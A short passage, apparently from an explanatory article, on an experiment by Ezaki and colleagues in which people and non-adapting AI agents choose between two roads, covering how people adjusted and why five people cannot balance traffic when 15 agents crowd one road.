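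| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 91% |

People adapted to the agents, which hardly adapted to anyone. They seem to have learned more from their own travel times than from an accurate picture of the group. In groups with only five agents, people guessed on average that 63% of the players were AI.

Ezaki and colleagues filled the groups that needed more people first, so differences between group sizes may have other causes. This does not affect the arithmetic in the last row. If 15 agents crowd one road, five people cannot balance the traffic even if they all take the other. The agents' trips then take 80 minutes and the people's take 40, although any single agent could cut its trip to 44 minutes by switching roads.
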